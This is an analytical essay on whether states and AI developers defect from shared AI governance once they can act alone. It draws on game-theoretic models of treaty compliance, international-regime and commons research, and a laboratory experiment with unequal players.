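# Do states and AI companies abandon shared rules once they can act alone?

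## The claim, its terms and how it can be tested

Multilateral AI governance is the set of rules, bodies and promises that several governments, and some of the companies that build AI systems, use to try to manage the technology together. Governments sign declarations at AI summits, the United Nations convenes advisory bodies, and the largest AI companies have published commitments about how they will test and release their models. There are few treaties, though the Council of Europe opened one for signature in 2024. Scientific reports also inform this work, including the International AI Safety Report, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says is backed by 29 national governments. Most of these arrangements are not legally binding. If a government ignores a summit declaration, the other signatories can complain, but they have no court to go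 to and usually no penalty to impose. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises a session at which a Malaysian minister stressed the need for agencies with enforcement powers. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of established international mechanisms for new technologies among the main hurdles to joint action.

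A common worry about such arrangements is that their strongest members will honour them only while they need the others. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contains a version of it: some countries treat AI as a key resource in strategic competition and put their own security and interests above global common goods. Its examples are export controls, technological blockades and the decoupling of supply chains. These may well be hostile acts, but none of them amounts, on its own, to breaking a shared AI rule. It helps to spell the claim out as a chain of cause and effect:

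1. A party depends on a regime for something it wants, such as money, technology, supplies or access.
2. The party acquires independent resources, meaning resources it controls without needing the other members' consent.
3. Its outside option improves. (The outside option is what it can obtain without the agreement.)
4. It defects, which is to say that it stops honouring rules that bound it.

The argument can fail at any of these steps. The country may never have depended much on the regime. It may grow rich but still be unable to buy what the other members supplied, above all their restraint. Or its outside option may improve but still be worse than staying.

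Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, states the dependence link most clearly, because he proposes to build a regime on it. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that comply with the safeguards of an international AI agency. Access to chips would be a key reason to join and also a reason to stay, since chips go out of date within years or even months and a country could not stockpile them and then leave. Belfield also lists ways to get around the agreement: smuggling, algorithms that need less computing power, and a domestic chip industry, which in September 2024 he judged to be years if not decades away.

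Nobody has built such a regime. Countries that import chips depend on the firms and governments that supply them, but they don't lose access to chips by ignoring a summit declaration. Much of existing AI governance therefore lacks the claim's starting condition, which is that dependence on others keeps states to the rules. A powerful state may still disregard a declaration, but it is hard to attribute that to newly gained independence.

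The word "regime" comes from the study of international relations. Krasner (1982), in *Structural causes and regime consequences*, defined regimes as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures that parties in a given field have all come to expect of one another. Put simply, a regime is the rules, bodies and expectations by which several parties govern one matter together. The nuclear non-proliferation regime, for example, includes a treaty, an inspectorate and a set of export rules among suppliers. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, points out that a regime may also contain no treaty, which is why the word suits AI. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, began by observing that regimes look like an anomaly for Realism, the view that states mostly look after themselves. The claim about defection is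 close to what a Realist would expect, but regimes exist in many areas, so the expectation needs checking case by case.

### One fishery and several ways to disappoint it

Suppose six coastal countries fish the same herring. None of them owns ocean-going boats, so they hire them from a common fleet, and a commission sets each country's yearly quota. Then one member, Arden, discovers oil and buys its own fleet. Arden can now do several things, and a newspaper might report any of them as Arden abandoning the commission.

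- It stays a member and lands twice its quota. This is breach: breaking a rule while remaining inside.
- It keeps to its quota in the commission's waters and catches the same herring a few miles further out, where the commission has no say. This is bypass: reaching one's goal by a route the regime does not control, without formally leaving.
- It gives notice and leaves. This is exit.
- It lets the others know that it could leave, obtains a larger quota and stays. This is renegotiation.

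Arden might also return the hired boats and then fish exactly as it did before. Journalists would not report that, so anyone who collects cases from the news would miss it.

Belmar, across the bay, has always had a large fleet and has never signed any agreement. Its catch may harm the herring more than Arden's does, but Belmar has not abandoned a rule, so its conduct is non-joining rather than defection.

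Breach, bypass and exit all count as defection. Exit counts even when the treaty permits it and the departing party follows the procedure, so "defection" here does not imply illegality. The terms of leaving can be severe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calls for 12 months' notice from a departing state and requires it to remove its large clusters of AI chips from its territory or make them permanently inoperable. This requirement is clearly meant to prevent a state from leaving with the means to act alone.

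The distinction between joining and defecting matters for AI because a player with a large lead may either refuse to join or get better terms for joining. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models entry into a two-player AI treaty as a separate round of the same game that decides whether members stay. A player will decline to join if it has a good enough chance of winning the race outside the treaty, values winning highly and thinks catastrophe unlikely. A leader that stays out for these reasons behaves like Belmar. Yet under plausible parameter values, joining can still be the better choice for a player with an 80 per cent chance of winning, and the player who is behind can offer concessions to make it so. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also links the incentives for joining to the capability gap, which it puts at around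 seven months between the United States and China.

### What the members of an AI regime share

Rivers and fisheries supply much of what researchers know about sharing, and whether they teach anything about AI depends on what kind of thing the members share. Economists ask two questions about a good. Does one party's use leave less for the others (rivalry)? Can a holder keep others from using it (excludability)? Blomquist and colleagues lay out the four combinations with international examples:

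| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves no less for others |
|---|---|---|
| Holder can keep others out | Private good: an oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network |
| Keeping others out is hard | Common-pool resource: ocean fish stocks | Public good: a stable climate |

A common-pool resource is one where each person's use leaves less for others and it is difficult to keep anyone out. Such resources are not always ruined. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) retells the dispute between Garrett Hardin and Elinor Ostrom on this point. Hardin argued in 1968 that herders will ruin a shared pasture, but he modelled one open to everybody, with no rules. Ostrom's research documented irrigation districts, inshore fisheries and alpine pastures that their users had governed for centuries, and these had members, rules and monitors.

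AI safety is closer to a public good. Once researchers publish a method for testing models, any developer can use it without using it up, and if it prevents an accident that would have affected several countries, those that paid nothing benefit too. This encourages free-riding, or enjoying a benefit while leaving its cost to others, as when a country neglects disease surveillance and relies on its neighbours'. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) infers that AI safety may be underfunded by default, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise describes actors who have reason to free-ride on others' safety investments. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that even rivals gain from sharing certain safety research and information.

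The resemblance is imperfect. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox" in which work that makes models safer often makes them more capable too. Better tools for reading a model's inner workings, for example, can improve oversight and also help build stronger systems. A state in a technological contest therefore has a reason to keep its safety research secret, which excludes others from using it. The chips, money and specialists that safety research needs are also rivalrous, since one project's use of them leaves less for others.

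How much one defector matters depends on how the good comes about, and here Blomquist and colleagues borrow three patterns from the literature on public goods. Some goods are the sum of everyone's efforts, so a defector subtracts its own share. Others are only as strong as the weakest contributor, as with disease control, where a single outbreak can spread everywhere; if AI accidents are like that, one careless developer can undo the care of the rest. Still others need one success by anybody, such as a breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended, and there a defector hardly matters. The same paper notes that a powerful state may find a public good worth supplying alone, whatever others do. In that situation independent resources push against the claim, because the member that could most easily leave is also the one that can afford to pay for everyone. (The authors add that great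 powers acting without coordination may also speed up a race.)

Compute means both the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems and the amount of calculation they perform. One cluster in early 2024 had 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and drew more than 25 megawatts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) classifies compute as having the key attributes of a private good. Two users cannot run different calculations on the same capacity at the same moment, and whoever holds the chips can shut others out, for instance by unplugging the network cable. By contrast, anyone can copy published data and algorithms. Garrido-Merchán wants to extend the idea of the commons to all of AI, but concedes that a commons is hardest to sustain for compute because it is so easy to meter and deny. He finds the ordinary commons problem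 in the electricity and cooling water that data centres draw from shared supplies. Publicly funded supercomputers, such as those of the European EuroHPC programme, are the main case in which many parties pool compute.

Compute therefore corresponds to Arden's boats in the herring story, and the herring correspond to AI-developing countries' shared exposure to one another's accidents and misuse. Comparisons with rivers and fisheries work reasonably well for understanding how new equipment affects a member's temptation to go its own way, but less well in two other respects.

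One difference is the power to punish. Downstream countries cannot cut off an upstream country's water, but chip suppliers can refuse to sell to an AI developer. River cases will therefore tend to understate suppliers' power over a developer, at least until it can make its own chips. The other difference is how soon harm appears. When a country overfishes, catches shrink within a few seasons, including its own. A developer that skimps on safety may see nothing go wrong for years and then cause harm that later restraint cannot repair, so members have less chance to learn from small losses.

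### Five questions for any case

A case supports the claim only if it survives these questions:

1. Was the party bound?
2. Did the resource arrive before the change in conduct?
3. What form did the change take?
4. Did similar parties without the resource act the same way?
5. Does another cause, such as a new government or changed preferences, explain it better?

Arden, for example, belonged to the commission, bought its fleet in March and landed twice its quota that autumn. The breach followed a new resource, which fits the claim. But if Corrin, a member that still hires its boats, also doubled its catch that autumn because the price of herring had tripled, Arden's fleet would explain little. A change of government could also explain the breach if, in June, Arden's voters had elected a party that had campaigned against the commission for a decade. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives this rival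 cause particular weight for AI, where one administration may negotiate safety standards and the next may abandon them. A new government and a new resource can also both contribute to a breach, and a single case will rarely show how much each contributed.

Timing is hard to establish because governments act on what they expect. A country that has ordered a fleet may start ignoring the commission before the first boat arrives. The relevant date is when the resource became reasonably certain, and an author can usually find a date that supports their thesis.

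The comparison with similar parties matters because conduct alone is weak evidence of its cause. Raustiala defines compliance as conformity between behaviour and a rule, and shows that it often comes about by accident. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas near what the industry wanted to catch anyway, and recorded compliance was almost perfect, though evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. After the Soviet economy collapsed, its successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because output had fallen, and pollution with it. If such an economy recovers and the pollution returns, a careless observer will conclude that the state defected once it had money, even though the treaty had never restrained it.

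Compliance can mislead in the same way. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) compare states to school orchestras, which play few wrong notes because they choose pieces they can manage. They define an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A member with ample resources of its own gives up almost nothing by keeping to a shallow agreement, so its compliance is weak evidence against the claim. One such member would still refute the strict version, that independent parties always defect. Testing the more plausible version, that independence makes defection more likely, requires evidence from demanding agreements and from members both with and without resources of their own.

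## When keeping an agreement pays

A better outside option makes leaving an agreement more attractive, but a government's choice also depends on what it gains from the agreement, what it would gain by cheating, and how much it cares about later years. Economists and political scientists usually model this choice as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose that Arden and Corrin, two of the herring countries, agree on quotas between themselves and hire one fleet together. In any single year each would earn more by overfishing, whatever the other did, yet both earn less when both overfish than when both hold back. If they met only once, both would overfish. But they fish the same water every year, so each can make its own restraint depend on the other's. Four quantities then decide what Arden does:

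- c, its payoff in each year that both countries comply;
- d, its payoff in the one year when it cheats and Corrin still complies;
- w, its payoff in each year after the agreement has collapsed;
- δ (delta), the weight it puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year counts for as much as 9 now.

Here d is larger than c, and c is larger than w. Suppose also that Corrin would answer any cheating by ending cooperation for good, which game theorists call the grim strategy. If Arden always complies, it receives c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). If it cheats, it receives d once and w in every later year, which adds up to d + δw/(1 − δ). So compliance pays when

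c/(1 − δ) ≥ d + δw/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives c ≥ (1 − δ)d + δw, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − w)

The top of the fraction is what Arden gains in the year it cheats, and the bottom is how far its yearly payoff falls afterward. With d = 5, c = 3 and w = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Arden will keep to its quota if it gives next year's payoff at least half the weight of this year's.

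Now Arden buys its own boats. It would no longer be stranded if the agreement collapsed, so w rises to 2.5 and the threshold to 0.8. A government with a δ of 0.7, which would have complied before the purchase, will now cheat. If w reaches 3, no δ below 1 is high enough, because Arden can then get as much alone as from the agreement.

So far, the example illustrates the worry about independent members. But the same boats may also make the quota more profitable, since Arden no longer pays for hire. If c rises to 4 while w is 2.5, the threshold falls to 0.4, lower than before Arden owned any boats.

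| Arden's situation | d | c | w | Lowest δ at which it complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired boats | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Own boats, which help only after a collapse | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Own boats, and fishing alone pays as well as the agreement | 5 | 3 | 3 | none below 1 |
| Own boats, which also make the quota more profitable | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| The same, but cheating pays more too | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.57 |

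New resources can therefore weaken or strengthen compliance, depending on which payoffs they change. If they add the same amount to all three payoffs, neither difference in the fraction changes, and so the threshold stays the same. This means a country that merely grows richer has no more reason to cheat. A country does have more reason to cheat if the new resource replaces something the agreement used to supply, as a domestic chip industry would under Belfield's scheme for rationing chips.

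The condition also assumes that Corrin notices at once. If Corrin takes two years to notice, Arden collects d twice, and the threshold in the first row of the table rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. The value of w also depends on what the others do to Arden after the collapse. *Strong States' Noncompliance, Absence, and Self-Interest*, a note on treaty law, argues that powerful states fear retaliation and lost reputation less than weak ones do. If so, their w is high from the start, though they may use that advantage to bargain for better terms rather than leave.

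### Why states comply

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) doubt that governments often make this calculation. Officials have little time, and reopening a settled question costs money, so by default they follow the established rule. Governments also shape treaties to suit their interests before they sign, and sometimes discover what those interests are in the process. Officials generally accept that law binds them, and anyone in a ministry who proposes an outright violation must work hard to persuade colleagues.

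They treat this propensity to comply as a working assumption and acknowledge that nobody could verify it. It is unclear, for example, how to score Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but left its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia alone. They do cite Keohane's survey of two centuries of American foreign relations, which found only forty theoretically interesting cases where the government seriously considered whether to honour an inconvenient commitment.

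In their account, most failures have more ordinary causes than greed. Treaty language is often ambiguous. GATT, the postwar trade agreement, prohibited import quotas. When American steel producers demanded protection, the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for Japanese firms to limit their sales "voluntarily", and whether this broke the rule is debatable. Many governments also lack the capacity to do what they promised. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries without the necessary expertise. Large social and economic changes also take time, so a state may look non-compliant while it is still making them.

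If many breaches result from limited capacity, independent resources should often improve compliance, because a government that can pay its own inspectors no longer breaks the rules for lack of them. This is a second reason that members may not abandon rules once they can act alone, and it requires no assumption about payoffs. But Chayes and Chayes do expect some deliberate violations, mainly when the circumstances behind the original bargain have changed considerably, as they have for a member that no longer needs what the bargain gave it. Their view implies that such defections are rare, but it doesn't establish what happens when the conditions for one are met.

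Downs and colleagues, who call this position the managerial school, accept that compliance is high and punishment is rare. But they argue that states choose treaties they would find easy to keep. They belong to the enforcement school, which holds that demanding agreements survive only if cheating brings a large enough penalty.

Downs and colleagues illustrate the point with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff if they had no agreement. A treaty cuts both tariffs equally. As the cut deepens, both countries gain more from the treaty, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. With δ at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 per cent, a threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. That figure depends on the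 payoffs chosen for the model and does not carry over to other treaties, but the general result does: each step towards a deeper agreement takes a larger threat to sustain.

Punishment in this model deters cheating if the cheat loses at least as much from it as they gained. It doesn't have to be fair or resemble the offence. Other members can impose it without a court, by retaliating on their own or by linking the matter to something else the cheat wants. A member whose new resources make retaliation easier to bear is harder to deter, so the group can't sustain as deep a treaty. The members may foresee this and write a weaker one. Nobody then defects, but the member's independence has still reduced how much the group cooperates.

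### The record on depth and punishment

Downs and colleagues looked for agreements that required large changes from states and worked without enforcement, and they found few. The 1972 SALT interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze launchers for intercontinental missiles at about the number each side already had or was building. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying emissions came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol.

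START, the later treaty on strategic weapons, is an awkward case for Downs and colleagues because it cut warheads by about 40 per cent and had no enforcement provisions. They answer that the cut looks deep only in comparison with what the Soviet Union would have built, and the Soviet Union no longer existed. This is reasonable, but it shows how much freedom analysts have in judging an agreement's depth. States may also expect punishment even when a treaty has no penalty clause. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that expected punishment helped sustain some US–Soviet arms agreements that had no formal enforcement.

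Enforcement of trade agreements grew stronger as governments committed to more. Under GATT, either party to a dispute could veto a ruling, and members used authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to cut trade barriers much further in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling stands unless every member opposes it, and permission to retaliate follows automatically. In European integration, member states likewise strengthened the European Court of Justice as they took on more obligations.

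Downs and colleagues also examined well-known breaches, because they reasoned that these should be less distorted by states' choice of easy treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious and had more compliance problems than any other arms agreement. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, and two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. Eleven international fisheries commissions, all weakly enforced, also had persistent compliance problems. Limited capacity explains little of the noncompliance in either case. Some of the naval treaty's terms were vague, but the navies knew how much their ships weighed. The main violators of the fisheries rules were often rich countries that could have afforded to monitor their fleets but saw little point in restraining their own fishermen while others ignored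 the rules.

Both schools can cite the rules on oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then required separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could see whether a ship had them, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school can credit the easier inspection and the enforcement school the detention, but because both came at the same time, the case doesn't show which mattered more.

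Managerial theorists have a fair answer to the charge of shallowness, and Chayes and Chayes had made most of it three years earlier. Shallow agreements sometimes lead to deeper ones. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained no substantive obligations, but two years later the Montreal Protocol required members to halve their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out altogether by that date. Governments also tolerate a good deal of cheating without giving up on a treaty. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which most observers considered a flagrant breach of the treaty limiting missile defences. The United States complained for years and made progress on other arms agreements conditional on a solution, but never seriously pursued withdrawal. The Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to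 eliminate the radar.

The American linkage was certainly pressure, but nobody there played the grim strategy. Permanent collapse is best treated as the upper limit on what a threat can achieve, not as a description of how governments behave. A treaty that members sometimes break may still achieve a lot. Raustiala argues that poor compliance does not by itself show that a rule has failed to change behaviour.

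Downs and colleagues present the breaches they cite as counterexamples to sweeping managerial claims, not as typical cases. They concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Their evidence also doesn't settle whether enforcement leads to deeper agreements, since states that want a deep agreement may be more willing to accept penalties.

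### Does signing change what a state does?

If states sign only treaties they already intend to follow, a treaty may do little to restrain a member whose situation changes. Researchers tested this on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. States that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions. They can't formally withdraw the promise, and the Fund neither rewards signing nor punishes refusal. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than comparable non-signatories.

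von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 members between 1967 and 1997. Among states that eventually signed, the share imposing restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the last four years before they did so. That is what one would expect, given that the Fund encouraged members to sign once they had removed their restrictions. She then used a statistical model that tries to correct for differences nobody can measure directly, such as how committed a government is to open markets. In her estimates, such selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the treaty's apparent effect. What remained was a reduction of 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and almost nothing after that. She concludes that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, which unwilling states don't pass, and that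 it has little constraining power if the conditions that led a state to sign later change.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, dispute von Stein's conclusion, which would weaken the case for relying on promises to hold a newly independent member. They say that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that prepares for years before signing may be doing so because of the treaty, in which case the early change is part of the treaty's effect. They also found a technical fault in von Stein's model. One of its variables equals 1 only for states that have already signed, so it predicts signature almost perfectly and makes the estimates unreliable.

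When they removed only the correction for selection from her model, the estimated first-year effect rose from 9.8 to 13.7 points, a much smaller difference than she had reported. More of the gap came from how each study accounted for time. They then matched signatories with similar non-signatories and found effects close to the original ones.

Simmons and Hopkins make the stronger argument on method, though Simmons was defending her own result, and matching can't remove differences that nobody has measured. So some constraining effect probably exists, but its estimated size depends heavily on the statistical model. A later review by Simmons, *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, still lists selection among the field's weaknesses.

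Von Stein's estimates also come close to directly testing whether independent resources lead to breach. A government controls its foreign-currency reserves without needing the Fund's consent. Signatories with larger reserves were, if anything, slightly less likely to restrict payments, though the estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Signatories using the Fund's credit were clearly more likely to restrict them. This doesn't show that dependence causes breach, because countries borrow from the Fund when they are short of foreign currency, which is also when they are most tempted to restrict payments. The estimates also come from the model that Simmons and Hopkins criticise. But if independent money were the main cause of breach, one would expect the opposite pattern.

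### Agreements with many members

A country that cheats on a two-party agreement loses everything the agreement gave it, but if it leaves an agreement among twenty, the other nineteen may carry on and it still benefits from what they do. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to study treaties that no outside authority can enforce. In one, the number of members, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on one another. The other is a repeated game with a stricter requirement than the grim strategy. When the time comes to punish a cheat, the remaining members must still prefer carrying out the threat to forgiving the cheat and starting again. In both models, such agreements can do little to improve on no cooperation when many countries share the resource.

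In a simplified example, ten identical countries can cut pollution. Each unit cut is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. Members of an agreement also consider one another's benefits, so each of k members cuts k units. If one member leaves, it goes back to cutting 1 unit, and each remaining member cuts k − 1.

| Members | Payoff to a member that stays | Payoff to a member that leaves |
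|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A country that leaves an agreement of four saves 7.5 in costs and loses the benefit of only 6 units of cuts, so it gains by leaving. An agreement of three just holds. Three would still be the limit with a hundred countries, because the number of outsiders doesn't affect what a country gains or loses by leaving. Full cooperation would give each of the ten countries 50, compared with 9.5 if nobody cooperated, but each would rather be the only one outside the agreement.

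No country in this example has acquired anything new. Countries are tempted to leave only because the others can't exclude a leaver from cleaner air. So when a member leaves a large and demanding agreement on a public good, that is weak evidence that it left because it could act alone. If members share something they can withhold, such as chips or access to a market, a leaver loses more and a larger agreement may hold.

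Actual environmental agreements are much larger than the one in the example. Harstad notes in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that they have 25 members on average, and more than three quarters have over five. The number in the example is small because it assumes that members do everything that is best for them jointly, and that they can penalize a leaver only by cutting less themselves. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) relaxed the first assumption by letting members cooperate only in part, and found that agreements could then be large and could grow over time.

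The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases looks more like this. In its first period, 35 countries committed to cuts averaging 5 per cent from 1990 levels. Downs and colleagues suspected a similar trade-off between depth and membership, but said they did not know if it was real. The countries in the example are also identical, and the result would change if one of them had much more money than the rest, or much more to gain from clean air.

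## Unequal members sharing one resource

The ten countries in the pollution example were identical, so none had more reason than the others to act on the group's behalf. Mancur Olson, an American economist, considered groups in which one member has much more at stake. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a shared good to justify providing all of it alone.

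Suppose the six herring countries could charter a patrol ship to keep poachers out. The ship costs 10 a year and is worth 18 to the six of them together. If each country gains 3, none will pay 10 alone, so they need an agreement to share the cost. If Arden instead has by far the largest fleet, so that the ship is worth 12 to Arden and 1.2 to each of the others, Arden will charter it alone and gain 2. The others will probably contribute nothing, which Olson described as the small exploiting the great. Arden pays for everybody because of its large fleet, which earlier gave it a reason to cheat on its quota.

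This has limits. A second ship would cost another 10 and be worth 8 to Arden and 0.8 to each of the others, or 12 in all. The group would gain from it but Arden would not, so Arden stops at one. Arden's willingness to pay also depends on its stake in the herring, not its wealth. If its fishermen leave for jobs on the oil rigs, the first ship may be worth only 8 to Arden, which will then stop paying even though it is richer than ever. And although Arden can charter a ship for the others, it can't limit their catch for them.

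Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found something like this pattern in NATO, where in 1964 the larger economies tended to spend a bigger share of their income on defence than the smaller ones.

### When one power dominates

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made a similar argument about the world economy in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973). He held that the slump was so deep and long because no country was stabilising the system by keeping its market open to goods that others couldn't sell, continuing to lend abroad in bad times, and supplying cash in a banking panic. Britain could no longer do this, and the United States could but wouldn't. Political scientists developed this argument into hegemonic stability theory, the idea that an open and orderly world economy is most likely when one state is much stronger than the rest.

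The American half of Kindleberger's story does not fit the theory that strength produces leadership. Krasner found a similar problem in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976), which compared the distribution of economic power with tariffs and trade flows since 1820. The theory fitted most of the nineteenth century and the years from 1945 to 1960, but it did not fully fit 1900 to 1913, the period between the wars, or the years after 1960. Krasner argued that this was because governments keep their old policies until a crisis forces them to change. Duncan Snidal added, in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), that a few middle-sized powers may together do what a dominant power does, and that a dominant power may force the others to contribute.

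Keohane replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that regimes can outlast the power that built them. Setting up a regime takes a lot of effort and resources, and a dominant state may have to provide much of both. Once the regime exists, it gives members information about one another and makes each new bargain easier than starting from nothing, so they have reason to keep it going after the dominant state has declined. His evidence from the 1970s was mixed. Western oil importers created the International Energy Agency in 1974, when the United States no longer had the spare oil to rescue its allies in a shortage. The agency did little to restrain the scramble for oil in 1979 but did somewhat better in 1980.

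Keohane asked what happens when the strongest member weakens, while the worry about AI is that a member grows stronger, but his argument is still relevant. Making its own chips doesn't show a country what its rivals are doing in their data centres, so if a regime provides that information, the country would still lose something by leaving. But Keohane's reasons for valuing a regime apply to members in general, and they don't guarantee that the strongest member will value it enough to stay.

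### Irrigators, foresters and fishers

Farmers and fishers who share a common-pool resource have left a much larger record than dominant powers have. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted for generations with others that had failed, and drew out eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
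2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users take is in proportion to what they put in.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
6. Users can settle disputes cheaply and nearby.
7. Governments let users organise themselves.
8. In large systems, small groups sit within bigger ones.

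Equal wealth is not on the list. In later work, though, Ostrom named conditions that make users more likely to organise in the first place, and one was that they depend on the resource for a large part of their living. The claim about defection also assumes that dependence helps.

Field studies disagree about how unequal wealth affects cooperation. In *Village Republics* (1988), a study of villages in southern India, Robert Wade found that irrigation councils worked when their members had a strong private interest in the water, and that members with more land had a stronger interest. That is close to Olson's argument. Jeff Dayton-Johnson found the opposite tendency in 54 Mexican irrigation systems, where farmers maintained the canals less well when landholdings were more unequal. In 18 forest groups in Nepal, George Varughese and Ostrom found that differences in wealth did not reliably predict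 whether people organised. In a 1982 study of Texas shrimp fishing, Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap traced failed agreements to differences in skill. The best fishermen did not want to accept the same quota as everyone else.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating wealth and exit options as one thing. A large landowner whose only income comes from irrigated rice is rich but cannot leave, while a poor labourer with a cousin in the city may be able to leave tomorrow. In irrigation associations in the Philippines, Masako Fujiie, Yujiro Hayami and Masao Kikuchi (2005) found that collective work was harder to organise where more households lived from something other than farming. Towns change villages in other ways besides providing non-farm work, so the correlation is only suggestive. Still, households with other income need the canal less, so this measure is closer to the claim than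 land ownership is.

*Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (1993), by Ostrom and Roy Gardner, describes the closest field parallel to newly gained independence. On Nepal's irrigation canals, farmers near the head get water first, as an upstream country does on a river. Many of these canals began at a dam of stones and brush that floods repeatedly destroyed, and the farmers at the head needed those at the tail to help rebuild it, which gave the tail farmers bargaining power. A permanent concrete dam ended the need for their labour, and systems that had one shared water less evenly between head and tail. The farmers at the head still used the canal and had not become rich, but they needed their neighbours less. This supports the claim, although outside agencies often built the concrete dams and also changed who managed the canals.

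A fishery can behave differently, because anyone who stops fishing also stops depleting the stock. But a country that leaves a fisheries commission and keeps fishing still depletes it.

### Games among unequal players

Laboratory experiments can vary one kind of inequality at a time, which no village study can. For *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) recruited 436 people online and put them in pairs. Of these pairs, 203 finished. In each of at least 20 rounds, both players received tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied each player's contribution by that player's "productivity" and split the total equally between the two.

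At a productivity of 1.6, each token a player contributes brings 0.8 back to that player and 0.8 to the partner, so giving costs the giver 0.2. Full cooperation can last if both players meet the repeated-game condition from the herring quotas, which here becomes

δ × (partner's productivity ÷ 2) × partner's tokens ≥ (1 − own productivity ÷ 2) × own tokens

A player with 75 tokens whose partner has 25 therefore compares a cost of 0.2 × 75, or 15, with a gain of 0.8 × 25, or 20, so the threshold is 15/20, or 0.75. When both players have 50 tokens, it is 0.25. The rich player gives up more by cooperating and loses less when a poor partner retaliates. The table compares the thresholds from this formula with what players did in the first 20 rounds.

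| Tokens (productivity) of the two players | Lowest δ for full cooperation | Share of tokens contributed | Gain over starting tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (1.6) and 50 (1.6) | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| 75 (1.6) and 25 (1.6) | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| 50 (1.9) and 50 (1.3) | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| 75 (1.9) and 25 (1.3) | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| 75 (1.3) and 25 (1.9) | none below 1 | 45.5% | 23.1% |

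Unequal wealth reduced cooperation when the players were equally productive, and reduced it further when the richer player was less productive. When the richer player was more productive, pairs contributed as much as equal pairs did and earned more than in any other treatment. That player lost only 0.05 on each token given. If giving brought a net gain instead, the player would benefit from giving regardless of what the partner did, and the pair would be privileged in Olson's sense. Even so, Hauser and colleagues prove that full cooperation becomes impossible in their game once one player holds nearly everything.

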